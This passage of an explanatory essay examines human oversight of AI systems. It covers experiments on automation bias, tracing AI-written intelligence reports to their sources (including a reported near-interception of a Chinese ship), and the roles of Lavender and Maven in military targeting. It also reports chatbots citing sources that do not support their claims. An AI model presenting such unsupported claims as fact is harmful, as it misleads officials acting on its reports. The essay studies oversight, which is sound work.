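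*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known field experiment. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals, making 3,002 decisions in all. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations than those working alone, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales increased compliance but did not improve the quality of decisions compared with recommendations alone.

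The paper's conclusions have since changed. In 2025, Lane and colleagues reported that both groups with AI did better than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which unexplained recommendations improved decisions and explained ones did not. The newer version attributes the difference to explanations reducing "productive overrides", in which a person spots a bad recommendation and rejects it. Evaluators who saw explanations also rejected more proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance. The experiment used the panel's opinion as the right answer, so it cannot show whether the rejected proposals would have succeeded.

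According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the technology company Okoone, the researchers think such explanations could be useful in fraud detection, where an organisation may prefer caution. But when a welfare office flags claims too readily, its caution protects only its own money. Claimants are harmed if a fluent explanation makes officials readier to accept an accusation against them.

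In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these added to their own information and improved their accuracy.

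Digital Health Insights reports that explanations from a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, but that the doctors' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This could help a hospital decide which cases need a second opinion.

In the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI performed together. That average probably covers both useful and useless explanations. An explanation is most likely to help when it points to something the reviewer can check. If the allowance office's software gives the reason "no medical evidence in the ten papers selected", the official knows to look for a doctor's letter. The reason "the evidence does not support a lasting condition" sounds just as sensible but gives the official nothing to look for.

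### Evidence, uncertainty and warnings

A system can present evidence without giving a verdict. In one such design, which the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, the user considers a possible answer and the system supplies evidence for and against it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) compared this design with ordinary recommendations, a combination of the two, and no AI. Participants had to choose which evidence to open, so that none of it would influence them by default. The design did not significantly improve performance, and participants made limited use of the evidence. The system would still have determined what counted as evidence even if they had used all of it.

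There is better evidence for showing uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. A system can also convey uncertainty by offering several answers when its confidence is low and one when it is high. In a randomised trial, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-size sets that were equally likely to contain the right answer. A set can still mislead people if the right answer is missing, as when a face search returns only innocent people.

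Showing reviewers less detail can sometimes improve their judgement. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose sorting an AI's scores into a few categories, with boundaries chosen to offset the ways people misread the scores. If officials overreact to the difference between 70 and 74, for example, the screen could show both as "medium". However, whoever sets the boundaries gains influence over the decisions, and the reviewer cannot see differences within a category.

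Warning reviewers about AI errors is easier than any of these measures. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had people diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture. An AI advised them on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same 40/60 mixture of dark and light cells. In the first experiment, with 175 students, people who had read that 20 per cent of the advice was wrong made fewer errors on these ten pictures in the second half of the task than people who had read nothing about accuracy. They did not make significantly fewer errors than people who had read that 80 per cent of the advice was correct.

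The students without a warning estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent, closer to the true 17 per cent than either other group's estimate. But a reviewer can know how often an AI errs without knowing which answers to doubt, and these students still followed its bad advice.

In the third experiment, people who had the AI's help and a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, which made bad advice especially harmful. Vicente and Matute did not test a more specific warning that the AI has trouble with nearly balanced mixtures. Ángel Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested that kind of warning by giving 225 people descriptions of how well an AI did on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people recognise the AI's failures and rely on it more where it did well.

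Specific warnings therefore look more promising than general ones, but an agency must first find out where its system fails, for instance by planting test cases or sampling what the system discarded. It must also update the warnings when the system changes, because reviewers who expect the old errors may overrule answers that are now correct.

### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

People tend to think harder when they expect to justify themselves. In an experiment with a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) found that participants made fewer automation bias errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the car experiment, participants who held the AI more responsible for the outcome made more wrong switches, which is consistent with this finding but is only a correlation.

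In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience wants to hear. An official who knows that the manager dislikes overrides will find reasons to agree with the machine. It also helps if the audience cares about how the person reached the decision, not only how it turned out.

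An office that requires written reasons only for overrides makes agreement the easier choice. Beck and colleagues' participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when each correction took extra work. Matschak and colleagues suggest asking for reasons when a reviewer switches from an initial answer to the machine's, but they did not test this. Asking for reasons for both overrides and switches would bias reviewers less against the machine's answer, but it takes more time, and reviewers can easily paste in the same sentence every time.

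### Letting a rule combine the answers

A person and a machine can also answer separately, and a rule can then combine their answers. Neither sees the other's response, so neither answer can influence the other. If three judges are each 90 per cent accurate on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 97 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, it will be right only 90 per cent of the time.

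The largest test concerns medical diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research led by Nikolas Zöller that used more than 2,100 written case descriptions with known diagnoses. The researchers used over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models to simulate groups of different sizes and kinds. Groups of AI models did better than 85 per cent of the individual human diagnosticians. Mixed groups did better still, and adding even one AI to a group of people, or one person to a group of AIs, clearly improved the results. People often got the diagnosis right when the AI got it wrong, and vice versa.

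For example, suppose each judge lists possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the rule gives one point for a first choice and half a point for a second. One doctor lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, another lists heart failure and then a clot, and an AI lists the clot first. The clot wins with two points, though neither doctor ranked it first.

This works less well when one official and one system answer a yes-or-no question. If they disagree, a fixed rule must favour one of them, and if it always favours the same one, the other's answer has no effect. The rule needs more judges, more possible answers or a reliable measure of each judge's confidence. The diagnostic results were likewise strongest for open-ended questions.

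The research used written cases rather than patients, and early AI models such as ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3. People may add less to a more accurate AI, unless the rule gives their judgements less weight or they still catch its errors. The method also takes a lot of work, because a person must judge every case in full. A passenger unit could not do this for 100,000 bookings, but it could have two analysts and a second model judge the hits separately.

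### Oversight work over three months

Nearly all these experiments lasted less than an hour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect.

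After about two months, the researchers added six features to the interface. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read, which made the work more stimulating, and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues, which gave them a sense of community. They could also save conversations for later, write to students, receive feedback on their comments and see the assistant change once in response to those comments. However, they remained unsure whether their comments mattered.

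The study did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, and some of the popular features could make mistakes harder to catch. Tutors who pick the most interesting conversations may miss errors in dull ones. If they read a colleague's comment before forming their own view, they may repeat the colleague's mistake. An interface could prevent this by hiding comments until each tutor has submitted a judgement.

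Several tutors also enjoyed learning from the assistant. Faas and colleagues warn that such learning can make overseers' judgement depend on the system they are supposed to assess. A tutor who has learned a method from the assistant would have difficulty noticing that the method is wrong, even if the assistant's latest answer is hidden.

The tutors sometimes gave contradictory comments because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. No change to the interface can resolve this. Until someone decides, there is no agreed standard for what counts as an error, so nobody can tell whether a tutor's errors follow the machine's.

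### Accuracy and satisfaction

| Design | Evidence on accuracy | How people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before advice | People resist both good and bad advice | They find the AI less useful |
| Cognitive forcing | People accept fewer wrong suggestions | They dislike the most effective versions |
| Explanations | No significant gain on average | They follow the AI more in some experiments |
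| Evidence without a verdict | No significant gain in the 2024 test | They make limited use of the evidence |
| Uncertainty or a set of answers | Gains in several experiments | – |
| General warnings | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but worse than no AI in one test | They become more cautious |
| Specific warnings | Some gains | They rely on the AI more where it does well |
| Accountability | Fewer automation bias errors in a simulation | – |
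| Combination by rule | Large gains in simulated diagnosis | – |
| Filters and sharing for overseers | Not measured | They find the work more stimulating and sociable |

Gains in accuracy come mainly from designs that give the reviewer new information about the machine's reliability or add a separate judgement. Explanations and more pleasant interfaces have a weaker record on accuracy, but they may still help in other ways, such as giving a claimant an answer or keeping good staff. Ratings of trust and satisfaction are a poor guide to which designs work, because people can dislike a tool that makes them think and prefer one that misleads them.

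Combining a person's answer with the machine's by rule has some of the strongest evidence on accuracy, but the person no longer reviews the machine's answer, which is the step the other designs try to improve. The final decision belongs to whoever wrote the rule.

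## Tracing an AI-written report back to its sources

Many analysts and officials now receive information in reports written by AI systems, and to judge a report they need to know where each statement came from. Provenance is the record of the sources and processing steps behind a statement. For a sentence about a ship's cargo, it would include the shipping document, any translation, the search that found the document, the reasoning from the document to the sentence, and every later change to the wording.

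### Selection, inference and wording

Generated text is harder to review than a match or a score because it combines three kinds of work in one document. The system has selected some sources and left out others, drawn conclusions from those it selected, and chosen the words.

Suppose a ship's cargo list includes 400 ring magnets. According to an engineering website, some centrifuges for enriching uranium use ring magnets. In an intercepted call, the buyer insists on fast delivery. An analyst asks an AI system about the cargo, and the system writes that the ship is carrying centrifuge components for a nuclear weapons programme.

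All three sources in this invented example are real and accurate, but loudspeakers also contain ring magnets. The system may have missed an email in which the buyer also orders loudspeaker cones, which would be a fault of selection. It treated a possible use of the magnets as the actual one, which is a fault of inference. It then stated the result as fact, without "may" or "probably". Someone who reads only the finished sentence cannot tell whether anything went wrong, or at which step.

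A reviewer checking a face match at least has both photographs, but the reader of an AI-generated report has to find the sources to compare it with. When the report is well written, the reader has little reason to look for them.

### The Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026), Lillis and Cohen described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

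*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how the report came about. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, discovered the mistake and halted the operation.

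People made every decision along the way. The table shows what each of them could probably see, though parts of the last column are inferences from the published accounts.

| Who was in the loop | What they did | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst, querying the chatbot | Accepted its finding | Intelligence about the manifest, the chatbot's answer and perhaps its sources |
| The analyst, formatting the report | Circulated it | The finding and the finished report |
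| Officers planning the interception | Began the operation | A report in the usual format, apparently with no clear sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| The boarding team and aircrews | Prepared to carry it out | Presumably their orders and a briefing |
| The officials who checked | Halted it | The underlying intelligence and the way the analyst had used AI |

The analyst may have shown automation bias. The officers who planned the interception had a different problem, because they apparently did not know they were relying on a machine and had no conflicting evidence. More readers of the same report would not have helped, and the operation stopped because somebody looked at different material.

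The account rests on anonymous sources who did not all confirm the same things. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces paragraphs from CNN that attribute the plan to intercept the ship to four sources and the preparations to board it to two of them. One of those two and another source said that planes were in the air. A single source said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

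CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government, and that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN also did not specify where the ship was going.

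The kind of mistake is also unknown. The chatbot may have made something up, and three senators who asked for an investigation wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination". It may instead have found a document about another ship, or reasoned badly from accurate documents, as in the example of the magnets. An agency needs to know which happened, because a check that catches invented sources will not catch a bad inference.

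Other news outlets changed details of CNN's story within a day. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. In CNN's text, officials discovered this, and the analyst had put the report together. The change turns the analyst from the person who missed the mistake into the person who caught it. A reader can check this in a minute by comparing the two texts, but only because CNN's wording is available.

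### What intelligence standards ask for

American intelligence agencies have for years had rules on tracing reports back to their sources. *Intelligence Community Directive 203* sets standards for analysis, and *Intelligence Community Directive 206* sets requirements for sourcing. The Director of National Intelligence issued the current versions of both in January 2015.

Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain their main judgements are, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and conclusions. It also gives words of probability fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent. Directive 206 requires analysts to cite sources for the important information behind a judgement and describe anything that affects a source's quality, such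 as its age, access to the facts or possible bias.

These rules would have changed the sentence about the magnets. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the manifest is accurate. If it is, there is a 90 per cent chance that the system has matched it with the right ship, and if that is also true, a 60 per cent chance that the magnets are for centrifuges. The chance that all three are true is

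0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486.

An analyst who followed Directive 203 would therefore write that there is a roughly even chance the ship is carrying centrifuge parts. An officer who read that might ask for more information before sending aircraft.

The directives bind the intelligence agencies and cover analytic products, so they may not have formally applied to a military command's report about a ship. Even where they do apply, a language model makes compliance easier to imitate. It can write "likely" when nobody has estimated a probability, and add a paragraph on source quality when nobody has assessed the sources. Officers used to have some reason to trust the standard format, because producing it took an analyst time and training. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

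People produced badly sourced reports long before chatbots. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American agencies circulated about a hundred reports from an informant codenamed Curveball, who falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence controlled access to him, so most of the Americans who relied on his claims could not question him. AI lets one analyst turn an unchecked claim into an official-looking report much faster.

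IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons invoked these professional standards in September and asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the ship case and other reported failures. They wrote that strong standards should ensure that no circulated intelligence product "contains AI-generated errors". No standard can rule out all errors, whether AI or human, so a more realistic aim is for readers to be able to find an error before they act on it.

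Consistent rules would help people trace an AI-written report back to its sources. CNN found that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety procedures, and that the government has no single standard for verifying the tools' output. An officer who receives a report from another command therefore cannot assume that anyone has checked it in a particular way.

### The CIA's report without a human author

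According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the agency has used AI to create its first intelligence report without human involvement, possibly the first such report anywhere. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said he expected the agency to build "AI co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years.

"Without human involvement" describes how the report was written. People may still have gathered the information, and somebody may have read the report before passing it on. In one respect, a report may even be safer than the one on the Chinese ship if its readers know that a machine wrote it. But if AI helps to write every report, labelling reports as AI-assisted will no longer help readers decide which ones to check.

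*AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 article in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as delegation, which is a useful way to think about AI-written reports. Writing under the pen name Martin, a counterintelligence analyst explains that decision-makers cannot attend a foreign government's private meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles, so they hand over their "senses and sense-making" to people who can collect the information and interpret it.

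A decision-maker who delegates reading to an analyst may not know that the analyst has passed part of it to a chatbot. When officers question an analyst's judgement, they can ask which documents the analyst read and why those documents were persuasive. If a chatbot read them, the analyst can answer only by going back to the documents, which may take as long as reading them in the first place.

Other writers in the journal disagree about where the greater danger lies. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, argues that platforms that reward speed and easily readable products can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that this pressure rarely shows up as an immediate error. On that view, the ship report is unusual mainly because somebody noticed. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, worries more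 about the intelligence agencies failing to change, and warns that they could become obsolete before they realize it.

Their leaders mostly emphasise speed. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Admiral Frank Bradley heads Special Operations Command, where the analyst in the ship case worked. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports his view that faster gathering and analysis let his forces carry out missions that were once impossible. He also warned that hostile users of simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. This makes provenance more important, because a chatbot that searches open sources may collect material an adversary planted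 there.

U.S. intelligence agencies have known for some time that generative AI is unreliable. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported that they thought it should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". The comparison suggests that AI may offer good ideas, but that someone should check them before putting them in an official report.

### How often citations support the text

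Most people meet the same problem in AI search engines and research assistants, which answer questions in prose and attach links. Links that look like provenance serve as provenance only if the linked pages support the text and someone opens them.

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang proposed two measures of citation quality in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Across the four search engines they tested, recall averaged 51.5 per cent and precision 74.5 per cent. The answers that people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

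Several groups measured newer systems in 2025, using different tests.

Kevin Wu and colleagues had language models answer medical questions and checked each statement against the sources the models gave. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30 per cent of the statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers.

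Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose extracts that an ordinary Google search could trace, but the tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 per cent of 1,600 queries and seldom indicated uncertainty.

Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited search engines and "deep research" agents, which read many pages and write a long report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, depending on the system, so longer research did not guarantee that the links would support the text.

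These percentages measure different kinds of error, so they are not comparable. For example, a news answer can be correct but credit the wrong broadcaster, while a medical answer can cite a real page that does not contain the claim. Developers have since released much better models, so the error rates may well have fallen. But readers who find that nearly every link supports the text will have less reason to keep opening the links.

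Few people open the sources that an AI summary cites. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in 1 per cent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits with a summary, compared with 15 per cent without one. Not checking is often harmless, because someone looking up a film's running time has no need to see the source. Intelligence analysts probably check more often, but agencies do not publish figures on this.

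### Making a report easier to check

A report is much quicker to check when each claim links to the exact passage it cites. If the sources are only listed at the end, the reader has to work out which source supports which sentence. In the invented example, an officer who followed the link would find a manifest that lists ring magnets and does not mention centrifuges.

Such links show only what the system cited, so they would not reveal the missing email about loudspeaker cones. Some tools also write a sentence first and look for a matching source afterwards, so the link does not show where the claim came from. In intelligence work, the reader may not have permission to open the source. An agency could have a second AI system check whether each passage supports its claim, but a similar model may make the same bad inference.

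Directive 203 already requires analysts to distinguish source text from inference, and a template could enforce this. One column would quote the manifest, and another would state the conclusion, its probability and any alternative explanation. Officers could then quickly see that nobody had reported centrifuge parts and that the claim was inferred from the magnets.

The template works only if whoever fills it in correctly separates what the source says from what is inferred. If an AI system paraphrases the manifest as listing "centrifuge magnets", it has put an inference in the source column. Exact quotation is safer, and software can check it against the original. A quotation can still mislead if the system leaves out the sentence that follows it.

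An agency can save the analyst's instructions, the search terms, the documents the system retrieved, the model version and every draft. This record could show that the analyst asked a leading question, such as which nuclear components the ship was carrying, or that the system found the email about loudspeakers but left it out of the report. The same query may produce a different answer a week later, so an investigator cannot rely on running it again.

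A search record also helps an agency limit the damage from a false report. If the report on the Chinese ship stayed in a database, another chatbot could retrieve it and cite it as confirmation that the ship was carrying nuclear components. Analysts call it circular reporting when an apparent second source is actually repeating the first. With good records, the agency could find and correct every later document that relied on the report.

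Members of Congress have begun to ask about such records. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the senior minority members of two House committees requested a closed briefing in October on matters including the retention of AI-related documents. But few people will read a record of thousands of retrieved documents unless something has already gone wrong, so it is more useful to investigators than to an officer with an hour to decide.

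A second analyst can start from the raw material, with the question and the original documents but without the first report or its conclusion. This is the only one of these remedies that can catch faults of selection, inference and wording together. It also most resembles the check that stopped the interception, although the officials who made that check already knew what the ship report claimed. The second analyst should not put the same question to the same chatbot, because the two answers may agree for the wrong reason. A second analyst also cannot correct a manifest that somebody falsified before the agency obtained it.

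No agency has enough staff to trace every report back to its sources, so reviewers have to choose what to check. Choosing at random works poorly when one claim matters far more than the rest. Suppose a report contains 40 statements, four of them unsupported, and a reviewer checks five at random. The chance of finding at least one unsupported statement is about 43 per cent, but the chance of checking any particular statement, such as the one about the cargo, is only 12.5 per cent. Reviewers should therefore start with the claim that would justify the proposed action and trace it to its original source.

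The check also has to come early enough to affect the decision. Officials checked the report on the Chinese ship while a boarding team was getting ready and planes were in the air, and a slightly longer delay might have made their check useless. An agency could instead require a second analyst to agree before anyone orders an interception based on a single report. In an emergency, a commander might have to act without that agreement, but would at least know that nobody had checked the report.

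## Time, skill and authority to disagree

A second analyst can stop a mistaken interception only by disagreeing before it happens. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computer reported that American missiles were on their way. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. He had only minutes, but he knew the warning system was new and that a real attack was unlikely to involve only five missiles. His post also allowed him to report a malfunction, though his superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in the log.

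A reviewer can hold the formal power to decide but lack the time, skill or authority to disagree. Reviewers need enough time to examine the evidence, the skill to reach a judgement without relying on the machine's, and the authority to depart from its output without facing consequences that would deter a conscientious person. Gaube and colleagues class the overseer's knowledge as a human factor and the available time as an organisational one, and an agency that provides one can easily neglect the other.

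### Six minutes a case

Ten reviewers who work ten hours each have 100 hours between them. If the system flags 1,000 cases, they have six minutes for each. In general,

minutes per case = 60 × reviewers × hours each ÷ cases.

The formula leaves out how long a case actually takes to judge. If a sound judgement takes 20 minutes, the same ten people can judge only 300 cases, and the office would need 34 reviewers for all 1,000. Software can double the number of cases at almost no cost, but the office would have to double its wage bill to double the reviewers' hours.

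An average of six minutes per case may still be enough if some cases are easy. A reviewer with 100 cases could spend one minute on each of 80 and 26 minutes on each of the other 20. But the reviewer must be able to tell within a minute which cases are hard, and will spend only that minute on a dangerous mistake that looks routine.

### Twenty seconds a target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a much shorter review in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about an AI system called Lavender, which at one point marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, and felt that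 he contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval".

According to these officers, the army allowed this after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, though the officers did not say that the army attacked everyone on it. One person could go through the whole list in about 206 hours at 20 seconds per name, or 3,700 hours at six minutes per name.

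Checking a target's sex catches only one kind of error. Abraham's sources said the system also picked out police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a name with a militant, and most of them would pass the check. More time would have helped only if officers had used it to look at other evidence.

The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database used to cross-reference intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* also describes a process in which analysts assess the system's reports and a more senior intelligence officer can then confirm the strike.

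The army and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender was for, but their accounts of the review could both be right, because an army can require independent verification while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Records of how long analysts spent on each target would help settle the matter, but the army has not published any.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. By late November the Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but officials told several news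 organisations that a preliminary inquiry found American forces had hit the school.

The best-supported explanation is old data. The school was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, used satellite images to show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. American databases still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its database entry.

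American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That pace doesn't show how long each review took, because planners had compiled much of the list over many years. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers would also have checked the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. If a careful check takes two hours, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours of work, or about 83 analysts working 12-hour shifts for two days. The number of analysts who checked the targets is not public. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

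Reports on the Minab school strike give more direct evidence of haste. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the military's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and that two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The Decoder notes that American procedure makes checking the intelligence behind a target optional, and that it remains unclear whether anyone checked it in this case. If these accounts are right, the lack of time was partly a decision by the people in charge.

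### What Maven did, and what has changed since

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports so that staff can plan strikes in one program. According to the Post's sources, Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. But a former senior defence official warned the Post against concluding that AI had chosen the school, because the building was probably on a list already.

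Albergotti's sources go further and blame people, saying that analysts missed visible changes in the satellite images and failed to add public information about the school to the database. They think an AI system would have been less likely to make that mistake, since even a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the military's investigators had also considered whether AI was at fault. Officials pointed to human error instead.

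These accounts are compatible, because people could have let the database go out of date and Maven could then have helped commanders act on the old entry faster and alongside many more targets. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore argues that it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. No public evidence shows whether Maven picked out this building.

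It may be impossible to find out whether the armed forces used AI in a particular strike. When Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, investigated an American strike that killed a student in Iraq in 2024, a military spokesperson replied that the armed forces have "no way of knowing".

In September, Bloomberg reported that the US military and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, which The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether civilians use a building. The military has also added more public information and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

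Prompts to look again would have been useful in Minab, where a reviewer had little reason to doubt the file. But commanders had reportedly received warnings about old data and bypassed them. New warnings will make a difference only if a strike cannot go ahead until somebody has dealt with them, which takes time.

### Whether people lose skill when a machine does the work

A shortage of skill can have causes other than automation. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades when the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and they cannot all be trained targeting specialists.

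The best-known evidence that AI itself weakens skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared 795 examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. With samples of this size, the true fall could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

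That result is worrying, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the fall, because other things may have changed in the same months. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, and the computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the heavier workload might explain the lower detection rate. The patients may also have differed. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill was greater than the benefit of the software, or something else was making adenomas harder to find.

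A comparison group would help to separate these explanations. If detection had also fallen by four points at similar hospitals that never bought the software, only two of the six points could be attributed to AI. The study also could not show whether doctors had lost skill or were making less effort, and three months is too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the United States introduced early military AI to its targeting there. The analysis found no evidence that AI reduced harm, which is a fair challenge to claims that it did. To conclude that AI caused the increase, one would have to rule out changes in the number and kind of strikes as the cause.

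Randomised experiments give firmer evidence, though mostly about how people first learn a skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students a chatbot while they practised mathematics. These students solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without a chatbot, but scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam that nobody could use it for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. New office staff who always start from the machine's recommendation are more like the students given answers than those given hints.

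Without practice, some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and working out what to do next. A reviewer's work is closer to these mental tasks, because reviewers have to build a picture of a case and notice what does not fit.

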